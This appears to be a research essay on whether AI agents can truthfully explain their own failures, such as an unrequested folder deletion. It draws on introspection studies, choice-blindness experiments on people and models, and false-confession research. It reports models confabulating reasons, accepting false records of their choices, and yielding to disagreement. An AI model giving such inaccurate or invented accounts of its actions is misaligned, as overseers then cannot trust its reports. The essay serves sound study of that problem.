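1. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and each layer in turn revises the list. These numbers are the model's activations.
2. In every layer, each token's list yields three further lists: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents what the token needs from the text before it, the key represents what the token has to offer, and the value is the content it passes on.
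3. The layer compares the newest token's query *q* with the key *k*ₛ of every token *s* so far, and adds up their values *v*ₛ in proportion to how well they match. The result is Σ *w*ₛ*v*ₛ, where each weight *w*ₛ is proportional to exp(*q*·*k*ₛ/√*d*) and *d* is the length of a key.
4. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one.

The model computes the keys and values for each token using only that token and the ones before it. Those for the folder name "tmp_old" therefore stay the same however much text follows, and the software usually caches them to avoid computing them again. If the software deletes the cache, the same model reading the same text will compute the same keys and values, apart from rounding.

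So when the researcher asks about the missing folder, the model can read both the words in its context and some of what it computed at each word. Those computations might include a plan to delete the folder, formed before the model wrote the command.

This access is limited. A later token can read the layer-40 values of earlier tokens only in layer 40, which leaves only the remaining layers to turn them into words. Anything the model works out in its last layers is therefore hard to report. The model does not store its final probabilities, so if an agent ran a command but very nearly asked for permission instead, the text shows only the command. Stored values exist because they help the model predict text, which does not guarantee that the model can describe them.

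### What disappears before the question

OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless", so the developer has to supply the earlier conversation again. If a fresh copy of the same model receives the complete text, including the reasoning trace, it computes the same keys and values as the copy that deleted the folder, so it can explain the deletion just as well. A different model, or a newer version of the same one, computes its own keys and values, which may have little to do with what caused the deletion.

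Removing text also changes the internal state the model computes for the text after it. Suppose the agent wrote 300 words of reasoning and then the delete command, and the software drops the reasoning before the researcher asks why. The keys and values for those 300 words are gone. When the model processes the shortened text, it also computes different keys and values for the command, because the command now directly follows the list of folders. The model can no longer consult the internal state that produced the delete command.

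Whether a model can see its earlier reasoning depends on the provider and the model. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives an example in which inputs and outputs carry over from step to step but reasoning does not. Anthropic's API used to remove earlier reasoning automatically, according to Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, but Anthropic now says that this depends on the model. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that Claude can build on earlier reasoning if the developer's software sends it back. If something before the reasoning has changed, the developer can choose to drop the reasoning, but Anthropic warns that the model then answers without seeing it.

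Compaction removes even more, because the stored values for every summarised step disappear along with the text.

### Injecting a concept

A model that can read its stored values does not necessarily use them when it talks about itself. To test whether it does, an experimenter has to know what is in the model's activations, and one way to know is to put something there. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used concept injection, adding the internal pattern for a concept to a model's activations to see whether the model reports that concept.

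To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded its activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added one of these patterns to the activations while the model read the question and replied.

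A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, reported an injection, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. Without the last condition, a model could succeed by noticing that it was writing about, say, bread and inferring the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best injection strength and a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Injections also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions.

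Most trials still failed. With the pattern for "ocean" injected, the model said it detected nothing and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 replies suggested it had noticed the injection. That test is closer to an agent's situation, since nobody tells an agent what to look for. Even successful replies included details the model may have made up, such as that the thought felt "overly intense". Opus 4.1 dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

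### Disowning an inserted word

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to an agent's explanation, because Lindsey asked the model about something already in its own reply. Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but then filled in the reply with a random word, such as "bread" (developers call this prefilling). When Lindsey asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say that, it usually answered, correctly, that the word was an accident.

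Lindsey then repeated the conversation but injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, before the prefilled word. The model said more often that it had meant to say "bread". Injecting an unrelated concept did not have the same effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the prefilled word. The text was identical each time, so the model must have relied on internal values computed before the reply to judge whether the word was its own.

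When the model claimed the word as its own, it also explained why it had said it. In one example it confidently gave a plausible reason, while in another it started to give a reason and then backed away from it. Both reasons were confabulations, since the word was there only because Lindsey had put it there. The model used an earlier internal state to judge whether it had intended the word, but it made up the reason. Similarly, an agent might be able to tell that it meant to delete a folder without knowing why.

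Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested the stored values directly in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and then to say whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. When they prefilled "Haggis is", the model usually answered that someone had. They then replaced the stored keys and values for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis, without changing the text.

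Before the swap, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 in five subject areas. The swap lowered that probability to below 0.01 in four of them and to 0.16 in the fifth. In all eight areas tested, the opposite swap could make the model say that answers it had generated itself were prefilled. Swaps worked even after the answer was complete, just before the verdict, so the model apparently makes the comparison only when it has to give a verdict. These results are strong evidence that stored values can shape a later report. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test agents, whose own words alternate with large amounts of tool output.

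### Removing the injection before the question

In Lindsey's detection test, the injection continued while the model answered, so the model could have been noticing a current disturbance. An agent explaining a deletion would need information about a past state. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, therefore injected a concept only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first turn of a conversation. They had fixed the text in advance and stopped the injection before asking about it, so only the stored keys and values could carry any trace of the concept.

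When the researchers asked a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. After they added a document explaining how transformers store information, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. The model had information about the injection that it did not report by default. In readings from its inner layers, the evidence of an injection was strongest around layers 58 to 62 of 64 and fell sharply in the last few layers before the output.

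The results varied so much with the prompt that someone investigating a real failure would not know which prompt to trust. In Llama 3.3 70B, the same document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Qwen's best result came from a vague question about whether any concept seemed "salient", preceded by meaningless filler text. In several conditions, injection changed answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, more than it changed answers about the injection itself.

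*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) offers one explanation for why models often deny that a pattern has been injected. In Gemma 3 27B, some features push the model towards answering "no", and an injected pattern has to suppress them before the model will say yes. Removing the internal direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. An agent that reports noticing nothing unusual may therefore be giving its default answer.

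### Information that never reaches the answer

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, looked for the parts of the network that produce these reports. They showed models ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to name the affected token or answer "none". Only the first token of its answer counted, so it could not use its own earlier output as a clue.

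| Model | Named the right token after an injection | Named a token when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 12% |

Random guessing among the ten tokens would be right 10% of the time. But the team had selected concepts that worked well in earlier trials, and the figures are averages over six labelling schemes. When the labels were shuffled digits, Llama named a token in 87% of trials without an injection.

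The reports depended on two small groups of attention heads, the units within a layer that match queries to keys. "Gate heads" influenced whether the model reported a change, and "router heads" in a later layer influenced which token it named. Resetting the gate heads to their state in an undisturbed run made the model less likely to name any token, even if the router heads still carried the location of the change.

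In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) took more than 78,000 measurements on eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. No model identified better than chance whether Ferrara had altered its computation. In the two models for which Ferrara calibrated the strength of the changes, a simple classifier applied to the activations detected them with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its confidence in that answer was lower when Ferrara had intervened. Zou and colleagues chose concepts and settings that worked well, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

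*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a similar gap for an injected "pain" state. The state changed the model's behaviour, and researchers could detect it in the activations at the point where the answer formed. The model did not report the state more often than in matched control trials, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

### What the model notices

Even a correct detection may be little evidence of what the model detected. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a topic, but its activations were unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often classified these trials as injections. They still could not reliably distinguish prompt manipulations from injections when given "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer. Singh and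 colleagues conclude that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that models could detect that a concept had been injected without being able to identify it. The models then tended to name a common, concrete concept, such as "apple". This resembles the plausible guessing that Nisbett and Wilson described, except that the models' guesses follow a genuine detection.

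Zou and colleagues reply that sensing an anomaly still counts as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and is not just a direct translation of it into words. They may be right about the definition, but someone diagnosing a failure needs to know what went wrong, not only that something is unusual.

### Comparing the causes of choices and reports

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied preferences that a model had learned in training, so they did not need to inject a state for it to report. They adapted the experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models on the choices of imaginary characters with random preferences. Partway through training, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its description of its preferences correlated with its choices at only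 0.25. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model had learned to describe its preferences accurately without being trained on descriptions.

Over the same period, information about the preferences moved to earlier layers, where the model's existing machinery for putting things into words may be better able to use it. In an experiment that supported this idea, a 14-billion-parameter model described its preferences poorly when the team trained all 40 layers, but much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

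The team then built 32 pairs of models that made similarly good choices, but only one model in each pair reported on itself accurately. For each model, they measured which internal components contributed to its choices and which to its reports. The two sets had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. In the accurate models, choices and reports both relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate models, reports also relied most on layer 38, but choices relied most on layer 49.

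This approach could help an investigator judge a self-report without knowing the right answer. So far it has worked for stable preferences in specially trained models, not for an agent's account of a particular action. It may also help check training methods. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary training on correct self-reports could teach a model to give the right answer without using the internal signal it was supposed to report. Altering that signal during training reduced the problem.

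### Self-knowledge or resemblance

An older result seemed to show self-knowledge without any injection. *Looking Inward* (2024) reported that a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so better than a different model trained on the same facts. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, pointed out that a model's answers might fit its own behaviour best because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, even if it cannot examine its internal states. If so, its answers should fit the behaviour of a near-identical model almost as well.

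Song and colleagues tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They measured which sentence in a pair, such as a grammatical one and a faulty one, each model assigned a higher probability. They also asked each model which sentence was better English. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's, even when the two models are very similar.

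A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity effect would predict. In the grammar test, the correlations between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second test, on predicting the next word, also showed no same-model advantage, even on nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where the models could differ more.

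This objection also applies to the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for a model's own explanations. They used a different model family for comparison, not a nearly identical model, so resemblance could explain the advantage.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger or closed models might behave differently. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own tendencies, though performance on one task does not necessarily carry over to another. Concept injection also avoids the problem of resemblance, because a twin that read only the text could not detect the injection. The evidence for some privileged access is therefore strongest for artificial disturbances, and its role in ordinary self-description remains disputed.

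### From an injected concept to a deleted folder

An injected concept is out of place by design, but the causes of a real failure often fit the context. If an old note listed the folder as disposable, the model read the note normally and the note fitted the task, so a mechanism that detects anomalies would have nothing to respond to.

Knowing which concepts were active would not establish the cause either. Even if the agent could correctly report that it had represented the folder as disposable just before deleting it, the researcher would still have to rerun the task to find out whether the name or the note mattered.

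The experiments with inserted words give somewhat more support to an agent's claim that it did or did not intend an action, if the relevant text is still in its context. They give much less support to the agent's stated reason for the action, since the models invented reasons for words they had not chosen. An agent's denial that anything unusual happened is also weak evidence, because its activations may contain information about the event that its answer leaves out.

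For now, an agent's explanation of a failure deserves about as much trust as one from an equally capable model that has read the same record. Developers can give the agent a chance to do better by asking for the explanation before the context is compacted and by keeping the agent's reasoning in the context. Otherwise, even a model that can consult its earlier states will consult different states from the ones that led to the failure.

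## Defending a choice that was never made

An agent that explains itself from a record can be no more accurate than the record. Compaction leaves gaps, but what an agent reads about its past can also be false. A summary may list a check the agent never ran, or a user may misremember which of two options the agent picked. The researcher with the missing folder might ask why the agent went ahead after looking inside, when it never looked. Psychologists have put people in a similar position by handing them the opposite of what they chose and asking why they chose it.

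### A trick with two cards

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On six trials, the experimenter laid both photographs face down, slid one across the table, and asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice. On three of those six, the participant picked up the photograph they had not chosen. Each visible card hid a second card showing the other woman, and the experimenter's sleeve covered the switch.

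Participants objected at once on only 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13%. Even counting people who said afterwards that they had noticed something, the total was no more than 26%. Participants had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to choose. Unlimited time helped a little, but even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, people caught no more than 27% of the swaps on the spot. The researchers called this choice blindness. People fail to notice that their choice has been swapped, and they often give reasons for the option they didn't choose.

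Three raters, who did not know which trials involved a swap, scored the reasons for emotion, detail and certainty. They found no difference between reasons for swapped faces and reasons for real choices. The two sets were also about equally long and contained about as much laughter. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5% of those reports. Some reasons fit only the wrong face. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman was shown a dark-haired one and said he liked her dark hair. Others fit only the original choice, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the swapped photograph.

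In a 2006 follow-up with 80 people, Johansson and colleagues compared 163 reports about swapped faces with 228 about real choices, counting types of words and using a statistical measure of similarity in meaning. They also encouraged some participants to talk for up to a minute, to see whether longer reports would differ more. Again they found very few differences. One participant said a face she had not chosen reminded her of a good friend.

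Nisbett and Wilson could show that position had influenced their shoppers as a group, but not that it had influenced any particular shopper. Swapping the cards identifies individual reports that must be wrong. The 2005 article raises the possibility that people's ordinary reasons are wrong too, but the swap does not establish this. A report based on a memory of choosing can sound the same as one based on looking at the photograph, so a listener who has only the wording cannot tell which is which.

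### Moral opinions and pensions

People may care little which of two strangers is more attractive. In 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg ran a similar test on moral opinions, using a questionnaire that covertly reversed some statements after people had rated them. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that people noticed between a third and a half of the reversals immediately, and that some defended the opposite of the view they had just expressed on a contested issue.

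In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, McLaughlin and Somerville (2013) asked 100 people to plan an imaginary pension by dividing money among three to six funds. About five seconds after handing in their choices, participants saw their portfolio on a screen and explained why they had picked each fund. In two of the five rounds, an experimenter had replaced one fund, first with a similar one and later with one that was much riskier or much safer.

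Participants caught between 28.5% and 37.2% of the swaps. The experiment ended for anyone who caught the first swap, and the higher figure assumes they would also have caught the second. People who knew more about finance were more likely to notice. When people missed a swap, 62% of their explanations still fitted their original preferences, while 20% implied a substantial change. So people can overlook a false item without adopting the preference it implies.

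The pension study is also closer to an agent's situation than the card trick, because a long log is more likely to contain one false line than to be wrong throughout.

### Failing to notice and failing to object

*A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people miss swaps because nobody helps them recall their choice. The study repeated the card trick with 30 people. For one of each person's three swapped choices, the interviewer left the card face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the participant relive the moment of choosing. The interviewer asked what they had looked at first and what happened next, but never asked why. Participants detected 80% of the swaps after this interview, compared with 33% of the others.

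These figures include people who recognised the swap only later, some of them after the interviewer had revealed the trick. Participants immediately caught about a third of the swaps that followed guided recall and a tenth of the others. The interviewer also knew which cards were false and may have given hints, though the team checked the transcripts for them. And participants could recognise the wrong face by remembering the one they chose, without knowing why they preferred it, so the result is better evidence that people can remember their choices than that they can remember their reasons.

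Another possibility is that people don't expect an experimenter to deceive them. Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, tested this online with 200 people, half of whom knew that some of the faces would be false and that their task was to catch them. The warned half still missed 24% of the swaps, compared with 58% for the other half. Unwarned participants were less likely to notice a swap if the first one came late in the experiment. Vogel suggests they had learned to trust what they saw on the screen.

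The newest challenge is that many people notice the swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) asked 41 people to choose between colour photographs on a screen and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. After the experimenters explained the trick and showed them all the pairs, participants identified 84% of the swapped pairs and wrongly flagged few of the others.

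People who know about the trick can work out afterwards where it must have happened, so the later figure alone doesn't show what they noticed at the time. But 30 of the 41 had mentioned the changed pictures before anyone explained the trick. Their pupils also widened after swaps they didn't report, as pupils do when people are surprised. Of the ten people who never objected during the experiment, nine later said they had thought the false pictures were part of it. One of the ten was audibly surprised by the first false pictures but still gave reasons for choosing them.

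Vogel cites an earlier eye-tracking study that found almost no difference in pupil size between missed swaps and ordinary trials, so the dispute isn't settled. The answer may depend on the set-up, since Grassi and colleagues showed each picture for five seconds before asking for an explanation. But if Grassi and colleagues are right, some of the classic examples of confabulation aren't confabulation in the strict sense, because the speakers knew they were justifying a picture they hadn't picked. Like Bortolotti's shopper Swati, they would have taken the question as a request for a justification.

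Bortolotti and her fellow philosopher Ema Sullivan-Bissett consider two explanations of what people get wrong when they miss a swap. A person who picks one face and defends the other may be mistaken about what she chose. Or her choice may have changed when she saw the card, so that she is right about what she prefers now but doesn't realise she preferred something else a moment ago. They favour the second explanation, which makes choice blindness weaker evidence that people don't know their own minds. Vogel's finding that people who missed a swap were later more likely to choose the face they had wrongly received gives it some support. But a researcher who asks an agent about a deletion is asking about a past action, so an agent that now endorses a false version of events has still given the wrong answer.

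### The prediction for agents

If agents are like the people in these experiments, an agent that reads a false record of its own action will often accept the record and justify the action as fluently as one it really took. This should happen more often when the original decision was close, because people catch fewer swaps when their preferences are weak. It should also happen more often when the record has been reliable so far.

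People can also make the opposite error and reject a choice they did make. In *The right face at the wrong place* (2024), Vogel, Hall and colleagues had people drag a cursor to the face they preferred. Sometimes the experimenters forced the cursor onto the wrong face but then displayed the right one. People rejected the face they had wanted on 59% of these trials, and did so very confidently. An agent might likewise disown a sound decision because the log shows a botched tool call just before it.

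A person holding the wrong photograph can't look back at the original choice, but an agent often still has its own earlier words in context. A fair test of the prediction therefore has to vary how much of the original text the model can read.

### Misattributed choices in people and models

Wu ran the experiment on both people and language models, using a task from chatbot training. In this task, a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Companies use these judgements to train a second model, which scores new answers. Some companies use language models instead of people as the judges.

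Fifty people each judged 20 pairs of answers. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the choice. Participants detected 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of them missed all four. One participant had chosen an answer explaining that Lucifer is called the "morning star" after the planet Venus. The answer shown in its place said that Lucifer was itself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

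People missed 91% of the swaps, but they clearly confabulated in only 21% of swapped trials, where their justification drew on the false answer on the screen. In 34.5%, it drew on the answer they had really chosen, so many people apparently remembered something about their choice but did not use it to question what they were shown. In another 35.5%, the justification was too vague to trace, such as "Good response. I like it". Language models did most of this sorting, though Wu reports that people checked the models' first round of classifications.

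Wu then gave fifteen models from eight companies 200 pairs of answers each. The models were from 2024 and 2025 and included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. They are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents.

Each model first chose an answer and explained its choice. In the next message, Wu congratulated it on preferring the other answer and asked it to elaborate. In a second version, the model first gave only the letter of its choice, with no reasoning. In a third, Wu said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider, without misstating the model's choice.

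| What Wu told the model | What its first reply contained | How often it went along |
|---|---|---|
| That it had chosen the other answer | The choice and the reasoning | Nine models: at most 1.5% of trials. Six models: 4.1% to 33.0% |
| That it had chosen the other answer | Only the letter of the choice | Significantly more often in four models; six still detected nearly every false claim |
| That the other answer was better | The choice and the reasoning | Median of 91.4% across thirteen models |

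The prediction failed for most models when they could read their earlier reasoning. Where it held, the results could look much like the human ones. In one pilot trial, DeepSeek-V3 chose answer B because B tried to move the conversation towards practical steps, and called answer A "unhelpful and repetitive". After Wu falsely claimed it had chosen A, it praised A for being direct and complained that B introduced a confusing tangent. The model corrected the false claim in the other 99 pilot trials.

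Wu writes in the abstract that removing the reasoning raises acceptance from near zero to over 50%. That fits DeepSeek-R1, which went from 1.5% to 51.7%, but not the fifteen models as a group, and acceptance fell in one model. The weaker overall result is still worrying for anyone running an agent like DeepSeek-R1. Wu's software had removed that model's private reasoning, as some systems do between turns, leaving only a single letter of its decision.

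However, the letter remained in the conversation, so a model that accepted the false claim could have found the mistake by looking back one message. Wu concludes that some models only match the claim against their earlier text, while the more robust ones go back to the two answers. The experiment can't quite establish this, because a model could also get everything right by reading the letter carefully, or by comparing the answers again, picking the same one and inferring that it must have picked it before.

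This last method should work worst when the two answers are close in quality. Models did accept false claims more often when their original preference was weak, as the research on people suggests. However, Wu did not measure strength directly, and counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with the human judges' preference.

In the third version, the model knew what it had chosen but gave up the choice because a person disagreed. The median rate of giving way was 91.4%, which is too high for careful reconsideration to be a likely explanation, although a change of mind is not always a mistake. Wu's human participants agreed with the dataset's official verdicts only 56% of the time, so many of these pairs had no obvious winner. The median excludes two models because a coding error combined the pressure with a false claim about their choice. The other thirteen gave way even if they had reliably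 corrected such a false claim when it was made calmly. Their failure resembles that of Grassi and colleagues' silent participants more than that of people who never notice a swap.

### Sticking to an answer marked as one's own

The word "you" in a false record of an agent's actions may itself influence the agent. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* by asking Gemma 3 12B questions such as which of two latitudes belongs to a given city, then letting it answer again. In some trials it could see its first answer, and in others the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx". In most trials they also gave it advice from a fictitious second model.

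Gemma changed its first answer in 13.1% of trials when that answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. It never changed a visible answer when it received no advice. But when the researchers told Gemma that the answer came from a different model of similar size, visibility made no significant difference. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. The effect therefore depended on whether the answer was presented as Gemma's own. Psychologists call the human version choice-supportive bias, because people come to think better of an option once they have chosen it. GPT-4o and o1-preview also showed the bias.

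Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to a drive for self-consistency. A less psychological explanation is that models learn from text in which people usually stand by what they have just said, and the models continue that pattern. Either way, an agent has some tendency to defend whatever is attributed to it.

That tendency has limits. In another experiment, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Averaged over trials with different kinds of advice or none, the model changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time and its real answer 8.8% of the time. It was evidently checking the question again instead of copying the planted answer, but few questions about an agent's past are as easy to check.

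Gemma and GPT-4o also gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose a model thinks its answer is correct with probability *p*, and an adviser who is right with probability *a* picks the only other option. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence in its own answer should become

*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*].

A model that is 80% confident should still be 63% confident after an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees with it. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, contrary advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have. When Gemma could see the answer, the advice still moved its confidence twice as far as it should have, after the researchers corrected for the boost from seeing it. So the same model can stick to its answer when nobody objects and still give way quickly when somebody does. Wu found roughly this contrast between a calm false claim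 and open disagreement.

### Changing a model's words as it writes

Wu made false claims about a model's earlier text but did not change the text. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) altered the text while models were writing it. Each time a model wrote "the" in answer to a simple factual question, the software replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model had to continue from there. Cetoli tested 19 downloadable models of about 2 to 72 billion parameters, with 10,100 trials for each.

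Three of the 19 models also judged the replies as a jury. The share of replies that explicitly remarked on an odd word ranged from 1% for Phi-4 to 46% for Qwen2.5-14B. Fewer than 0.1% of all replies said that a word had been substituted. Most replies became incoherent or fixated on the strange word, but 12% to 48%, depending on the model, still gave the correct answer.

Models that commented on the word usually gave an innocent explanation. Gemma 3 27B wrote that it had been trying to be playful. Qwen2.5-72B apologised for "Rowboat" and wrote that it had meant to write "That's all!" Qwen2.5-14B attributed the word to a typing error by the user. The first two claimed responsibility for words they had not chosen and invented an intention behind them.

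The models had reason to assume a stray word was a slip, since slips are far more common than tampering and nobody had told them that tampering was possible. Nobody asked them what had happened, so a model that carried on with its answer may still have noticed the change. The software also kept replacing "the" while models tried to comment on the problem. Cetoli included no frontier models and used the same standard template for all 19 models, which may have left some models' reasoning modes switched off.

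Cetoli also measured surprisal, which is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gave to the token it wrote. For all 19 models, average surprisal was 0.06 to 0.54 higher just after a substitution than in an undisturbed answer. Cetoli takes this as a sign that every model registered the change internally, whether or not its reply mentioned it. But the rise doesn't show that a model had information about the tampering, because any text is harder to continue after a nonsensical word, whoever put it there. The rise was also a poor guide to what models wrote, since gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise but remarked on the odd word in only 13% of replies.

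### Why re-reading is not remembering

The models that corrected Wu's false claims could still see the answers they had chosen, while the people could not, so the corrections don't show that the models had better memories. A person who silently picks a number has made a choice they can remember, but a model asked to do the same may not have made one.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which two models saw ten numbered options and an instruction to choose one secretly. Every run had the same text up to that point, and therefore the same internal state, so the runs could not have held different secret choices. Yet when the researchers later asked for the choice, the answers were spread across all ten options. When they instead wrote a particular choice into the context and labelled it secret, the models gave that option a probability of about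 99.9%.

After a model had named an option, it gave reasons for that option, even though it hadn't chosen one before it was asked. If the context already contained both a secret choice and a reason for it, the model gave that reason. The experiment shows that telling models to make a hidden choice didn't produce one, but they may still be able to hold one.

Re-reading protects an agent from a false claim as long as the original text is still in its context and nobody has changed it. If a user wrongly says that the agent looked inside the folder, the agent can search its tool calls and see that it didn't. But if the false statement is in a summary that has replaced those tool calls, re-reading the summary only repeats the error. A person's memory of a choice is separate from the photograph on the table. The memory may be weak, but swapping the photograph doesn't alter it, which is why Petitmengin's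 interviewer could help the participant recall the choice before the participant saw the false photograph.

A model can sometimes use stored internal values to reject an inserted word as not its own output. This doesn't remove the difference, because a fresh run given only the altered text will compute values that fit the alteration.

An agent without the original text can still reconsider the decision and ask whether it would have acted as recorded. This will expose a false record if the recorded action would have been absurd. It won't help if the two options were about equally good, or if the false version is what a sensible agent would have done. If the agent reads in a summary that it checked the folder before deleting it, it has no reason to doubt this, because checking first is ordinary good practice. If the summary is all the agent can read, the agent's agreement with it adds no evidence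 that the check took place.

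## Explaining a failure under accusation

People rarely ask about a failure in neutral words. The researcher with the missing folder might ask, "Why did you delete my data without checking?" The question implies that the agent deleted the data without checking and that the researcher blames it. Wu's models usually gave up their choices when somebody disagreed with them, and an accusation also expresses displeasure. Some innocent people confess when they are accused, so psychologists have studied how accusations affect them.

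### Confessing to a computer crash

Kassin and Kiechel (1996), in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, had 75 students type letters that someone read aloud at either a slow or a fast pace. The experimenter warned them not to touch the ALT key, because pressing it would crash the program and lose the data. After a minute the computer crashed by itself, and the experimenter accused the student of pressing the key. None of the students had pressed it, and at first they denied doing so. A second student, who was working for the researchers, then said either that she had seen the student press the key or that she had seen nothing.

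The experimenter wrote out a confession and asked the student to sign it. Afterwards, another accomplice asked the student what had happened, to find out whether they now believed they were guilty. Finally, the experimenter asked the student to reconstruct how they had hit the key.

| Typing pace | Witness claimed to have seen it | Signed | Believed it | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | No | 35% | 0% | 0% |
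| Fast | No | 65% | 12% | 0% |
| Slow | Yes | 89% | 44% | 6% |
| Fast | Yes | 100% | 65% | 35% |

Many students signed a confession they did not believe, which is compliance rather than confabulation. The students who supplied details, such as which part of the hand had hit the key, were confabulating. Almost all of them had typed too fast to remember each keystroke and had heard a witness give false evidence.

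The participants had reason to believe the accusation, since anyone can brush a key while typing quickly and an eyewitness is normally good evidence. The invented details are harder to defend because they came from neither the accusation nor the witness.

Pressing a key by accident is also much less serious than committing a crime, so later experiments have accused people of cheating as well. The review *False Confessions* counts 12 studies that used the computer crash and 17 that used a cheating test.

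*Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) combined 29 experiments in which the researchers knew who was guilty, and compared three styles of questioning. An accusatory interviewer assumes guilt, rejects denials and may exaggerate the evidence. An information-gathering interviewer builds rapport and asks for a full account before presenting evidence. In direct questioning, the control, the interviewer only asks whether the person did it.

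The odds of a false confession were 3.03 times as high under accusatory questioning as under direct questioning, and 4.41 times as high as under information-gathering. If 20% of innocent people confessed under direct questioning, about 43% would confess under accusation and 15% under information-gathering. Accusation did not produce more true confessions. Information-gathering produced more of them than direct questioning did, and may have produced more than accusation, though the latter difference was not statistically significant. Most participants were American college students, and Catlin and colleagues warn of possible publication bias.

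In another study, prisoners recorded one true confession and one made-up confession. Police officers and students both did poorly at telling them apart, although the officers were more confident. Listeners could not rely on how a confession sounded to judge whether it was true, as with the reasons people gave for swapped photographs.

*The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions* describes how a suspect may come to believe their own false confession. First, something makes the suspect distrust their memory. They then come to think they could have committed the crime, accept that they may have, and reconstruct a memory of it, often with help from the police. When the confusion passes, they typically retract the confession. An agent whose context no longer contains the relevant steps starts with no memory of them to distrust, so the accusation may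 be the most detailed account of the event it can read.

### Blaming circumstances

Outside interrogations, people usually err in the other direction, crediting their successes to themselves and blaming their failures on circumstances. Psychologists call this the self-serving bias. Amy Mezulis and colleagues pooled 266 studies of it in 2004. Coalson reports in an undergraduate thesis that the average effect was 0.96 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.02), which is very large for psychology. The bias is weaker in East Asian samples than in Western ones.

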